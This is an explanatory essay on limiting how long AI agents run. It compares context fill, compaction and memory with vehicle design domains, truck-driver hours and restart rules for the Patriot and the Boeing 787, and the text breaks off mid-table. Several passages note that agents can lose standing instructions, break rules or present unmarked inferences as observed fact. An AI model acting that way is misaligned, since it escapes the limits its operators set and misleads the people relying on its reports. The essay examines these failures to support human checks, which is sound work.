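# Session length, context and memory as limits on where an AI agent is trusted

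## What an operating envelope is, and four ways to measure how long an agent has run

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, such as running a command or searching the web, and reading the results. An operating envelope is the set of conditions under which people have shown such a system to work and allow it to act. Engineers have long written envelopes for machines, such as a range of speeds and altitudes for an aircraft or a fixed route for a driverless shuttle. The practice is new for AI agents, and the envelopes published so far mostly cover what an agent may access or change and which line of business it may work in. They leave open whether an envelope should also limit how long an agent runs. An agent that started a minute ago and one that has worked all day may be the same model with the same permissions, but the second has done and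 read much more, and some of that affects what it does next.

### How an agent runs

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls the tokens that go into the model on a given call the context, and the hard limit on their number the context window. The model carries no record of the task from one call to the next, so each input has to include whatever the model needs to know about the work so far.

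Software around the model, called the harness, turns these single calls into an agent. It runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages the context. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this loop in *How the agent loop works*. The harness sends the model the user's request, general instructions, descriptions of the tools and the history so far. The model answers with text, requests to use tools, or both. The harness runs the requested tools and sends back the results, and the loop repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool.

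Anthropic's example is a request to fix the failing tests in a file. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and three fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix in plain text. A turn can contain several steps, each made up of one action and its result. The third turn has two steps, the edit and the second test run.

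Everything in this exchange stays in the context, and the model processes it again on the next call. Most of it is usually tool output. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which describes a coding agent called OpenDev, puts tool outputs at 70–80% of the context in a typical session. Context fill, the number of tokens currently in the window, therefore depends heavily on what the agent opens. One long log file can add as many tokens as dozens of short commands.

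Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a context window of one million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for some older ones. The same page warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, which is called context rot. *Context Compaction Theory* uses "effective context window" for the point past which reasoning becomes unacceptably poor, and says this point is often well below the hard limit. It has to be measured for each model.

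When the context grows too long, the harness can compact it by replacing older parts with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a mechanism from January 2026 that starts when the input passes 150,000 tokens by default, though developers can set the threshold as low as 50,000. The model writes a summary, the system drops everything before it, and the work continues. The default summary prompt covers the state of the work, the next steps and lessons learned, but does not mention rules or prohibitions. AWS's *Compaction* lists a newer mechanism, labelled September 2026, alongside this one. Other products compact much later. The agent in Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* does so at 90% of the window, which on a million-token model is 900,000 tokens, six times Anthropic's default. The same model can therefore work under very different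 conditions in different harnesses.

Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost when compaction summarizes it. The guide advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness supplies again on every request. The warning matters most for standing instructions, which are rules about what to do or not do throughout the session. An instruction such as "never touch the production database" has no effect if the summary omits it.

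A session is a continuous run from a fresh start to a stop or a reset, and it may include several compactions. Claude Code starts each new session without the earlier conversation, but the harness loads the user's file of rules and up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes that the model saved in previous sessions. Information like this, which is stored outside the context and loaded into later sessions, is called persistent memory. It lets an agent continue earlier work, but it can also carry a wrong note into later sessions.

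### Envelopes for vehicles and for agents

The best-developed model for an agent's envelope is the operational design domain (ODD) used for self-driving vehicles. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes the standard definition from the engineering society SAE, which defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ASAM, another standards body, gives the example of a motorway system whose domain is a four-lane divided road in dry conditions. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the vehicle should hand control back to a human driver or reach a minimum risk condition when the conditions no longer hold.

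The definition has included time from the start, but only as time of day, the kind of condition a regulator sets when it permits driverless cars at night and bars them by day. The standard list omits how long the vehicle has been driving because an ODD defines the external conditions a system needs, as *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System* notes before it turns to internal ones. An agent's running time and the contents of its context are internal. Anyone who applies the ODD to software unchanged will therefore tend to leave them out, although the words "including, but not limited to" would allow them.

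*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) made an early case for applying the idea of an operating envelope to AI. It argued that nobody can assess a general-purpose model's risk across every conceivable use, so an assessor should first fix the domain, just as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than a "generic" one. The proposed domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the organisation's assets. None of these is running time, context or memory, which is unsurprising because the systems considered in 2023 were models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, which typically answered a request and then stopped. Khlaaf also invited others to add categories.

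By 2026 there were envelopes written for agents. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an "agent operational envelope" with five parts:

- Π, the actions the agent may take
- Σ, the subject areas it may reason about
- Φ, safety properties that must always hold
- Γ, the regulations that bind its decisions
- Λ, its level of autonomy, from suggesting (L0) to acting alone and reporting afterwards (L3)

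Their example is an agent that works as a compliance analyst at a financial company. It may flag a suspicious transaction and file a report on it, but it is not allowed to approve a loan and must never tell a customer that such a report exists. A run complies with the envelope if, at every step i, the action aᵢ belongs to Π, the subject of the state sᵢ falls within Σ, and all the rules in Φ and Γ hold. These conditions are the same at every step, and none of the envelope's five parts limits running time, number of steps, context or memory.

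Durations do appear in peripheral parts of the scheme. A test scenario times out after 60 seconds by default, and a certificate expires after a set period. Tuan and Sanyal also sketch, as an extension, a stronger form of verification in which a safety property must hold with probability at least 1 − δ over all runs of up to k steps. Such a guarantee would not extend past step k, so it would directly imply a cap on steps. But they propose it for agents with a short, fixed horizon, and k is not part of the envelope.

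Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft whose lead author is a former acting head of the US national bank regulator. They want a bank to make a testable claim about each agent, namely that it works reliably within a stated scope. They write the scope as S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C), where T is the degree of autonomy, O the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and C the controls around the agent. The domain O covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and how serious a failure would be. Again, it does not include running time, context or memory.

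C can include a limit on duration. Hsu and colleagues list "session budgets in steps, time, and spend" among 55 optional controls. Since C is part of the scope, and the claim lapses when an agent leaves any part of the scope, a bank that chose this control would in effect make session length a condition of trust. The draft's two worked examples are a coding agent and an agent that sorts alerts about financial crime, and neither has a session budget. Both claims are valid for one month or until something material changes. That limits the age of the claim but not the length of a session, so a five-day session is covered just as a five-minute one is.

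The omission does harm only if agents fail at different rates in short and long sessions. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical image classifier that is right about 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers will report 86%. With the actual mix of cats and dogs in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. The same applies to short and long sessions. If their failure rates differ, a test suite made up of one-minute scenarios measures the wrong mix, and a certificate based on it covers conditions that nobody tested.

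### Four quantities that can come apart

"How long the agent has run" can mean four things: clock time since the session began, step count, context fill (in tokens or as a share of the window), or carried-over memory (how much the agent has loaded from earlier sessions, and how old that material is). In everyday use, clock time, steps and context fill tend to rise together, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one to another.

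An invented example shows how the four measures can differ. Two agents use the same model, with a context window of one million tokens, and both start with 30,000 tokens in it. The first agent loads notes from thirty earlier sessions when it starts, then compiles a large program. It takes ten steps, each adding 4,000 tokens, and spends nearly all of its six hours waiting for the build to finish. The second agent has no earlier notes and renames functions throughout a body of code. It takes 400 steps in twenty minutes, each adding 1,000 tokens. Whenever its context reaches 150,000 tokens, its harness compacts it to 30,000, which happens at steps 120, 240 and 360.

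| At the end of the run (invented figures) | Build agent | Renaming agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 6 hours | 20 minutes |
| Steps | 10 | 400 |
| Context fill | 70,000 tokens (7%) | 70,000 tokens (7%) |
| Compactions | 0 | 3 |
| Carried-over memory | notes from 30 sessions | none |

Only the build agent would exceed a two-hour limit, and only the renaming agent would exceed a 100-step limit. Both finish with the same context fill, but the build agent still has its whole history in context, while 360,000 tokens of the renaming agent's work survive only in summaries. Context fill at one moment can't show this difference, so a harness that enforces a limit also has to log its compactions.

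In some real systems, too, step count and context fill are almost unrelated, sometimes by design. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), a testbed for agents on long tasks, the harness builds a new prompt for each decision from sections with size limits and never appends the raw record of earlier decisions, so the context stays small as the agent keeps making decisions. The Scroll system in *Context as an Environment* (2026) keeps the full session outside the context window, and at each step the model writes a short program that selects what it will see next.

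Experimenters can use the same method to find out why performance falls. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) includes a task in which an agent updates several account balances through a series of operations, then reports one of them. In one version, the operations arrive over the usual number of turns, but the harness carries the state forward and trims the history, so the context stays short. In another, all the operations arrive in a single turn, which removes the step-by-step process but keeps the volume of material. If performance falls only when there are many turns, a long context is not the explanation.

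Clock time differs from the other three measures because it can pass without affecting the model. A model's parameters don't change while it waits for a build, and if nothing is added to the context, its next input is the same after six idle hours. Waiting can still matter if a colleague changes the code in the meantime or a login expires. Claude Code's harness handles one such case by adding a note to the context when a file the model read earlier has changed on disk. The harness, like other programs, can also develop problems when it runs for a long time. These are reasons to check the files again or restart the software, but they are weak evidence that the model's judgement has declined.

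### Stop, reset and check

A limit also needs a consequence, such as stopping the agent. Anthropic's toolkit lets developers cap the number of tool-using turns or the money spent, but sets neither cap by default. An agent that hits a cap returns an error and no final answer. In the test-fixing example, a cap of two turns would end the run after the agent found the problem but before it made the edit.

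A reset restarts the work with a fresh context. It clears the accumulated history and sets the step count to zero, but it doesn't change persistent memory, so a bad note in the memory file remains. Compaction can't replace a reset because the session continues from a summary of the old context, which may include its mistakes. Reopening a saved session is even less like a reset, because Anthropic's toolkit restores the full earlier context.

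The third possibility is a check, in which a person or another system reviews the work before it continues. Anthropic's compaction feature can pause after the summary so that important material can be put back in, and a developer could use the same pause to see whether the summary kept the standing instructions. Tuan and Sanyal's design includes a monitor that can pause an agent, undo an action or call for help, but it is triggered by a broken safety rule, not by the length of the run. Hsu and colleagues also want an agent to halt, refuse or escalate when it finds itself outside its domain. In vehicles, the handover to a driver resembles a check, and the minimum risk condition resembles a stop.

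Many agents already run under context limits that manage finite space. *OptiMAS* (2026) describes a "capacity envelope" with a soft, a hard and a force limit on the size of the conversation, designed to keep as much useful information as the model can hold. The compaction thresholds at Anthropic and Docker serve a similar purpose. A limit on trust instead needs evidence that past some point the agent gets more of its work wrong or follows its standing instructions less closely. In reliability engineering, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far is called the hazard rate. The question is whether this rate changes with clock time, step count, context fill or carried-over memory, and if so, with which.

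## Time limits on automated vehicles, human drivers and ageing software

Regulators and engineers outside AI have limited operating time for decades, but for different reasons. In 2022 a taxi company in San Francisco could charge for driverless rides only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., when the streets are quiet. American truck drivers have to stop after eleven hours at the wheel because people tire. Airlines had to switch off the power on their Boeing 787s at least every 120 days because a software counter would otherwise overflow. The taxi rule concerns the vehicle's surroundings, the truck rule the driver's fatigue, and the aircraft rule the state that builds up inside a running program. The justification for a limit on an agent, and what it should measure, depend on which of these the limit resembles.

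### Operating hours as a proxy for traffic and light

Standards for operational design domains (ODDs) account for the time of day mainly through light. BSI's PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) both divide a domain into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (including illumination) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). Illumination is more precise than clock time, since 6 p.m. in San Francisco is light in June and dark in December. Wiesbrock's model of a domain for automatic trains also consists of surroundings: weather, track, crossings, signals and other actors near the line.

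Permits for automated vehicles can limit the hours they operate. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger transport, gave Cruise the state's first permit to charge fares in cars with no driver. *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) allowed Cruise to run up to 30 cars between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. on selected San Francisco streets outside the dense downtown core, at no more than 30 miles an hour. The cars could not operate in heavy rain or fog, and the CPUC's announcement of the permit also lists heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow.

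Cruise had proposed these hours itself, in line with the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved. The CPUC called them "lower-traffic, overnight hours" and listed them among the factors that reduced the risk. It had little driving experience to go on, since automated cars had covered fewer than two million miles in its pilot passenger programmes, and Cruise accounted for less than 1% of that, or under 20,000 miles. The rule allowed the cars to drive at night but not by day, so the time limit was a proxy for traffic, whereas in a permit for a car whose cameras need daylight it would be a proxy for light.

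Neither time limit is a proxy for wear. A Cruise car had to stop at 6 a.m. whether it had set out at 10 p.m. or at 5 a.m., but a limit based on wear would have let the car that started later run later. Other permits from the same period confirm this. In February 2022 the CPUC allowed Waymo, a rival company, to carry passengers with a safety driver at any hour and at up to 65 miles an hour, but restricted Cruise's service with safety drivers to the same night hours and 30 miles an hour. Later, Cruise could carry passengers anywhere in the city at any hour if it either charged nothing or put a safety driver in the car. Only its driverless service that charged fares still had to stop at 6 a.m.

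Cruise applied in December 2022 to extend that service to the whole city, at all hours and at up to 35 miles an hour. San Francisco's transport agencies objected. According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), 911 callers had reported 92 unplanned stops by automated vehicles between late May and the end of December 2022, most of them by Cruise cars. The city wanted to keep driverless services out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, partly because a stalled car would then hold up more people on buses and trains. A limit on operating hours can therefore also reduce the harm from each failure, even if the car fails just as often.

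On the same day in August 2023, the CPUC approved the extension and allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides around the clock. A regulator can lift a limit of this kind once it accepts that the system can handle the conditions the limit excluded, but this does not happen automatically. In 2022, Cruise and several supporters asked the CPUC to drop a requirement for a revised safety plan whenever the company wanted to change its hours, area, road types, speeds or weather conditions. The CPUC refused because a plan that is reasonable on quiet streets may not be enough on busy ones.

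### What a vehicle does when its conditions end

An automated vehicle also needs a way to stop driving when it leaves its domain, which SAE's standard J3016 calls the fallback. At level 3 (conditional automation), the system asks a person in the driver's seat to take over. At level 4 (high automation), which includes driverless taxis, the system itself has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. SAE defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't complete the trip. For example, if fog becomes too thick for the car to handle, it might pull over and park.

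A limit based on the clock is easier to obey than one based on weather because its timing is known in advance. A taxi that has to be off the road by 6 a.m. can refuse a long trip at 5.45, but fog may arrive halfway through a ride. A limit on steps or context fill also gives advance notice, so an agent's harness can choose a good place to stop.

Where a vehicle stops matters because stopping is not always safe. San Francisco's complaints were about cars that had stopped, some in front of buses or in the way of a fire engine. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between databases may likewise leave things worse than if it had never started. For the agent, the equivalent of the roadside would be a point where all the records are in one place and someone else could take over the work.

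### Hours at the wheel

The limits for truck drivers depend on how long they have driven and worked since they last rested. Under Part 395 of the US federal motor carrier safety regulations, as revised in 2020, a driver of a goods vehicle may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty. The driving must fall within 14 hours of coming on duty, even if the driver spends some of that time loading or waiting. After 8 hours of driving, the driver must take at least 30 minutes away from the wheel. A weekly cap also limits drivers to 60 hours on duty in 7 days or 70 in 8, depending on the carrier's schedule, and resets after 34 consecutive hours off duty.

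The rules therefore combine several counters, much as one could count an agent's steps and clock time separately. The 11-hour limit counts only driving, while the 14-hour limit keeps running when the truck is parked. Because stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous, a driver who meets unexpected snow or fog may drive for up to two more hours to finish the run or reach somewhere safe.

Road data support a limit on driving hours, but they don't show that it should be eleven. *The Impact of Driving, Non-Driving Work, and Rest Breaks on Driving Performance in Commercial Motor Vehicle Operations* (Blanco et al., 2011) used cameras and sensors in trucks to record crashes, near-crashes and other risky events. The rate of these events rose with the hours a driver had worked, including hours spent on other tasks, and fell after a break. But the rate was not significantly higher in the eleventh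 hour of driving than in the tenth. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration considered a ten-hour limit at about the same time, but kept eleven because it had no compelling evidence that ten would be safer. When risk rises gradually, data can show that long shifts are worse, but someone still has to decide how much extra risk to accept in return for more work.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

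Some software, by contrast, has a calculable time limit. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, the failure was caused by a small timekeeping error that grew for as long as the computer stayed on.

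When a Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next and examines only a small area around that point, the range gate. If the missile turns up there, the system tracks it. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time, which the computer's clock counted in tenths of a second. To use this count, the computer had to convert it to seconds, with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and cutting it short made each tenth of a second too small by about 0.0000000954 seconds. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error came to:

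- 3,600,000 tenths × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds
- 0.343 seconds × 2,000 metres per second ≈ 687 metres

GAO's table of errors implies the speed of 2,000 metres per second, but the report's text gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres.

Skeel noted in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the error was proportional to how long the system had been running, so the safe running time was easy to calculate. Two weeks before the attack, the US Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. The system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%, so the limit was 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

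The Army did not do this calculation. Its officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that very long running times could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long, because they assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have prevented the problem.

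Designers built the Patriot to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries guarded fixed positions continuously. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) reported that crews usually shut the computers off briefly after several hours anyway, without knowing that this protected them. The system had a limit on how long it could run reliably, but no one had written it down, and it went unnoticed until a crew left the computer on.

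### Restarting the Boeing 787

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did write down such limits for the Boeing 787. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2015), a Boeing laboratory test had shown that a software counter in the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into a failsafe mode. The notice doesn't give the counter's size, but it was probably a 32-bit signed integer counting hundredths of a second, since 2³¹ hundredths of a second is 248.6 days. Each of the aircraft's four main units ran the same count, so if they had all been powered up together, they would all shut down together and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, in flight or on the ground.

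The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days, less than half the time to failure. Each shutdown took about an hour of work and cost $85. The agency called this an interim measure while Boeing wrote new software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required airlines to install that software, at an estimated five hours of work per aircraft, and ended the shutdown requirement for aircraft that had it.

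Two other faults in the same aircraft depended on how long it had been powered on. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016) dealt with the possibility that all three flight control modules could reset at the same time after 22 days. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) dealt with a fault that could disable the check for out-of-date flight data after 51 days.

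| System | Continuous running time | What can go wrong | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | about 20 hours | the radar looks in the wrong place | no interval set before the attack |
| 787 generator control units | 248 days | the aircraft loses all alternating-current power | at least every 120 days, until new software |
| 787 flight control modules | 22 days | all three modules reset together | repeated power cycling |
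| 787 check for out-of-date data | 51 days | old flight data can appear as current | repeated power cycling |

The 51-day fault is the closest to what people fear from a long-running agent. A crew notices when the power goes out, but without the check, and with a network switch also failing, both pilots could see a wrong airspeed or altitude with no sign of a problem. Monitoring the displays would not reliably catch this, so there is good reason to restart on a schedule. Similarly, an agent that has lost a standing instruction may go on producing confident, well-formed work.

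### Software rejuvenation

Most programs that deteriorate do not fail at an exactly predictable time. They may fail to release memory they no longer need, leave files open or accumulate small errors, at a rate that depends on how they are used. Engineers call this software ageing. In *Software Rejuvenation*, Huang and colleagues (1995) proposed a general remedy: stop the program in an orderly way before it fails and immediately restart it from a clean internal state. This causes some downtime, but the operator can schedule it for a quiet hour, whereas a crash can come at any time.

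Ageing is still common in new software. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) found that four programs written by a language model all deteriorated under long workloads, on measures such as memory use, response time and throughput. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) found that memory use rose significantly in most combinations of program and programming language it tested. Some comparable human-written programs aged as much or more. The programs were ordinary applications, not agents, but an agent's harness can age in the same way.

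Some developers already restart the agent's session as well. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that were meant to run on their own for tens of hours. Compaction kept the context from overflowing, but after a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into idle loops. The developers began resetting each session every hour, with a message five minutes beforehand telling the agent to update its memory files, and found that this helped. They don't compare activity with and without the reset, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also expect the reset to become unnecessary as agents improve, much as the FAA expected of its 120-day rule.

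### What an agent has in common with them

What an agent is allowed to do can depend on the time of day, for the same reasons as with a taxi. A company might let an agent change its live website only during office hours, when engineers are there to notice a mistake, or only at night, when a mistake would affect fewer customers. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, use the driving ODD as a model for trusting a military agent only in a specific role and context. They caution that roads, speeds and weather are easier to describe in advance than a contested battlefield. But limits like these don't determine how long a session should last.

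Step count and context fill are more like a driver's hours or a Patriot's clock. They grow from a fresh start, depend on what the agent itself has done, and fall after a reset. But fatigue is a poor explanation for an agent's decline. A tired driver's body has changed and needs rest to recover, whereas a language model's parameters stay fixed. If the model does worse late in a session, the cause has to be the text in its context, the software around it or the task, which may have become harder. An agent needs no equivalent of ten hours off duty, because a harness can start a fresh context in seconds. Studies of truck drivers also give no reason to expect an agent to decline after eleven hours.

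The truck rules offer a way to set a limit when the risk has no sharp threshold. The Army could have found the Patriot's limit by multiplying two numbers, but no such formula exists for an agent that has read 300,000 tokens of a company's code. To set a limit for the agent, someone has to run many sessions, record when they fail and decide how much risk to accept, as with drivers. The risk may not rise steadily during a session, because an agent that has spent an hour learning how the code fits together may make fewer mistakes than one that has just opened the first file.

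Accumulated software state is the closest match, because an agent's context is data that a program can inspect, save and delete. But the Patriot lost nothing useful when its clock went back to zero. An agent's context holds the user's instructions, the results of earlier tests and the reasons for abandoning an approach that didn't work. A new agent without this information may repeat the failed approach or break a rule that the user gave only once. Unlike the 787's shutdowns, every reset of an agent discards information it may need, so resetting more often is not always safer.

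Richard and colleagues describe a case in which resetting the system would defeat its purpose. In their scenario, an agent maintains a picture of activity at sea so that each new officer on watch inherits an up-to-date view. The agent also passes on its own inferences without distinguishing them from what the sensors observed, so an officer can't tell which parts are reliable. Restoring the system to the state in which it passed its tests would remove the doubtful inferences, but also the continuity that the navy wanted. Because the software version hasn't changed, nothing in the usual procedures would prompt a new test.

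An agent that saves notes before a reset keeps some information it would otherwise lose, but it also keeps any mistakes in the notes. Unlike a 787's counter, which returns to zero at every restart, an agent that reloads its notes never quite returns to its original state. Limiting session length does not control the deterioration reported in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), which found that agents can get worse from one session to the next as their stored memory drifts, even though the model's parameters stay fixed.

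The older limits also differ in how long they last. Truck drivers still have hours-of-service rules because human fatigue can't be engineered away. The generator rule on the 787 ended with a software update, and Cruise's night-time restriction ended when the regulator approved a wider domain. An agent's limit should be temporary too. It should name the tested model and harness and be reviewed when either changes. The new version may be able to run for longer, or people may have started to use it in a way that the old tests did not cover, as happened with the Patriot in the Gulf.

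## When a limit on running time reduces failures: the theory

Whether a reset is worth the information it discards depends on how the risk of failure changes as the session goes on. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, is one way to work this out.

### Many small risks

The survival curve, S(t), gives the probability that a system has not failed by time t. Suppose 100 agents start the same task, 50 have not failed after 100 steps, and 5 of those 50 fail at the next step. S(100) is then 50%. The hazard rate at step 101 is the share of the remaining agents that fail at that step, which is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Here t counts steps, but it could also count hours or tokens.

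In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at every step. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, then it completes n steps with probability p^n. It can therefore achieve a success rate of at least s on tasks of up to n = ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

| Steps done correctly | Task length at 50% success | at 90% success | at 99% success |
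|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 69 steps | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | about 693 steps | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 steps | 1,054 | 100 |

In this model, an agent is as reliable at step 600 as at step 1. It may succeed on most short tasks and few long ones, but only because long tasks give it more chances to fail. A success rate that falls with task length therefore does not in itself mean that the agent deteriorates as it works, and is not in itself a reason to limit a session.

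Real agents depart from the model in at least two ways. First, they can notice a failed test and fix the cause, so only unrepaired errors should count against p. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs nine in ten of those errors has an effective p of 99.9%. Second, errors may not be independent, because an early mistake that stays in the context can make later ones more likely (self-conditioning). In that case, the hazard rises during the session.

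### Human working time as the clock

The main attempts to estimate agents' hazard rates use data from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed professionals on tasks that ranged from one second to 30 hours, and ran each agent about eight times on each task. For each agent, they fitted a curve of the probability of success against the logarithm of the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

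A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes this distinction and explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the agent's running time does not enter the calculation. The number of tasks in a session does not affect it either. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, even if an agent worked through them all in a single session.

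Horizons have grown quickly. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the agent could already do most of the tasks, and few of them were very long. METR later warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

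An agent that works four times as fast as a person needs ten hours for a task that takes the person 40. Someone who used a 40-hour horizon as a limit on clock time would therefore allow a session four times as long as any in the test.

The human times are also uncertain. Faisal reports that most of those in METR's new set are estimates, and Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the 228 tasks in the earlier set have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. They also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI models than tasks that take two minutes, though difficulty rose steadily outside that range. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time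 changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data are better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of how long a task to give one.

Agents may also perform much worse at work than in the tests. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published to estimate the horizon for an 80% success rate on real work. Naam's estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

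### What a limit does when the hazard is constant

Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's first results could be explained by a very simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long the work would take a human. The 50% horizon is then a half-life: the agent succeeds on half the tasks of that length, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long.

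The half-life also determines the horizon at any other success rate. The horizon for a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon:

- 80% success: 0.32 times the 50% horizon
- 90% success: about 1/7
- 99% success: about 1/70
- 99.9% success: about 1/700

An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of nearly 4 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. When Ord wrote, the best model in the data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for that model. METR had measured 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a somewhat larger gap than the factor of about three that a constant hazard predicts.

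With a constant hazard, the chance of failing in the next minute does not depend on how long the agent has already worked. Resetting the agent therefore does not reduce that chance, and the handover to a fresh agent adds another risk. Stopping a session early makes a failure in that session less likely, but only because the agent does less work. If the user starts another session to do the rest, the number of failures per hour of work stays the same.

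A check can still reduce wasted work, without making the agent more reliable, because it finds failures that have already happened. Ord describes an agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, and therefore a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. If nobody looks at the work until Tuesday evening, a good result takes four attempts on average, or eight days of work. If someone also checks on Monday evening and has the agent repeat any bad day, each day's work takes two attempts on average, or four days in total.

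Checks also limit how far an undetected error can spread. Suppose an agent that updates customer records makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 steps on average, at a constant rate, and later steps build on the bad record. If a person checks the work only at the end of a 1,000-step run, a mistake goes unnoticed for 500 steps on average. With a check every 100 steps that catches every mistake, the average falls to 50 and the maximum to 100. If each check catches only four in five of the mistakes present, the average is about 75. More frequent checks therefore reduce the damage from mistakes even though the agent makes just as many. This gives a company reason to require regular checks even without evidence that its agent gets worse over time.

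### When a reset helps

To find out when a reset is worthwhile, we need a model in which the hazard can change. Engineers often use the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp{−(t/λ)^k}. The scale λ sets how long the system typically lasts, and the shape k sets how the hazard changes. If k = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If k > 1, the hazard rises with time, as for a part that wears out. If k < 1, it falls, as for a batch of parts in which the faulty ones break early.

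In an invented example, an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task in one session. Someone then splits the task into two halves and gives each to a fresh session, with a perfect handover between them. The total risk that the agent accumulates by time t is (t/λ)^k. A session half as long therefore has (1/2)^k times the risk of the full one, and two of them together have 2 × (1/2)^k, or 2^(1−k), times the original risk. For k = 2, this is half the risk, and the chance of success rises to the square root of 0.5, or about 71%. The other figures in the table come from the same calculation.

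| Shape of the hazard | One session | Two sessions | Four sessions |
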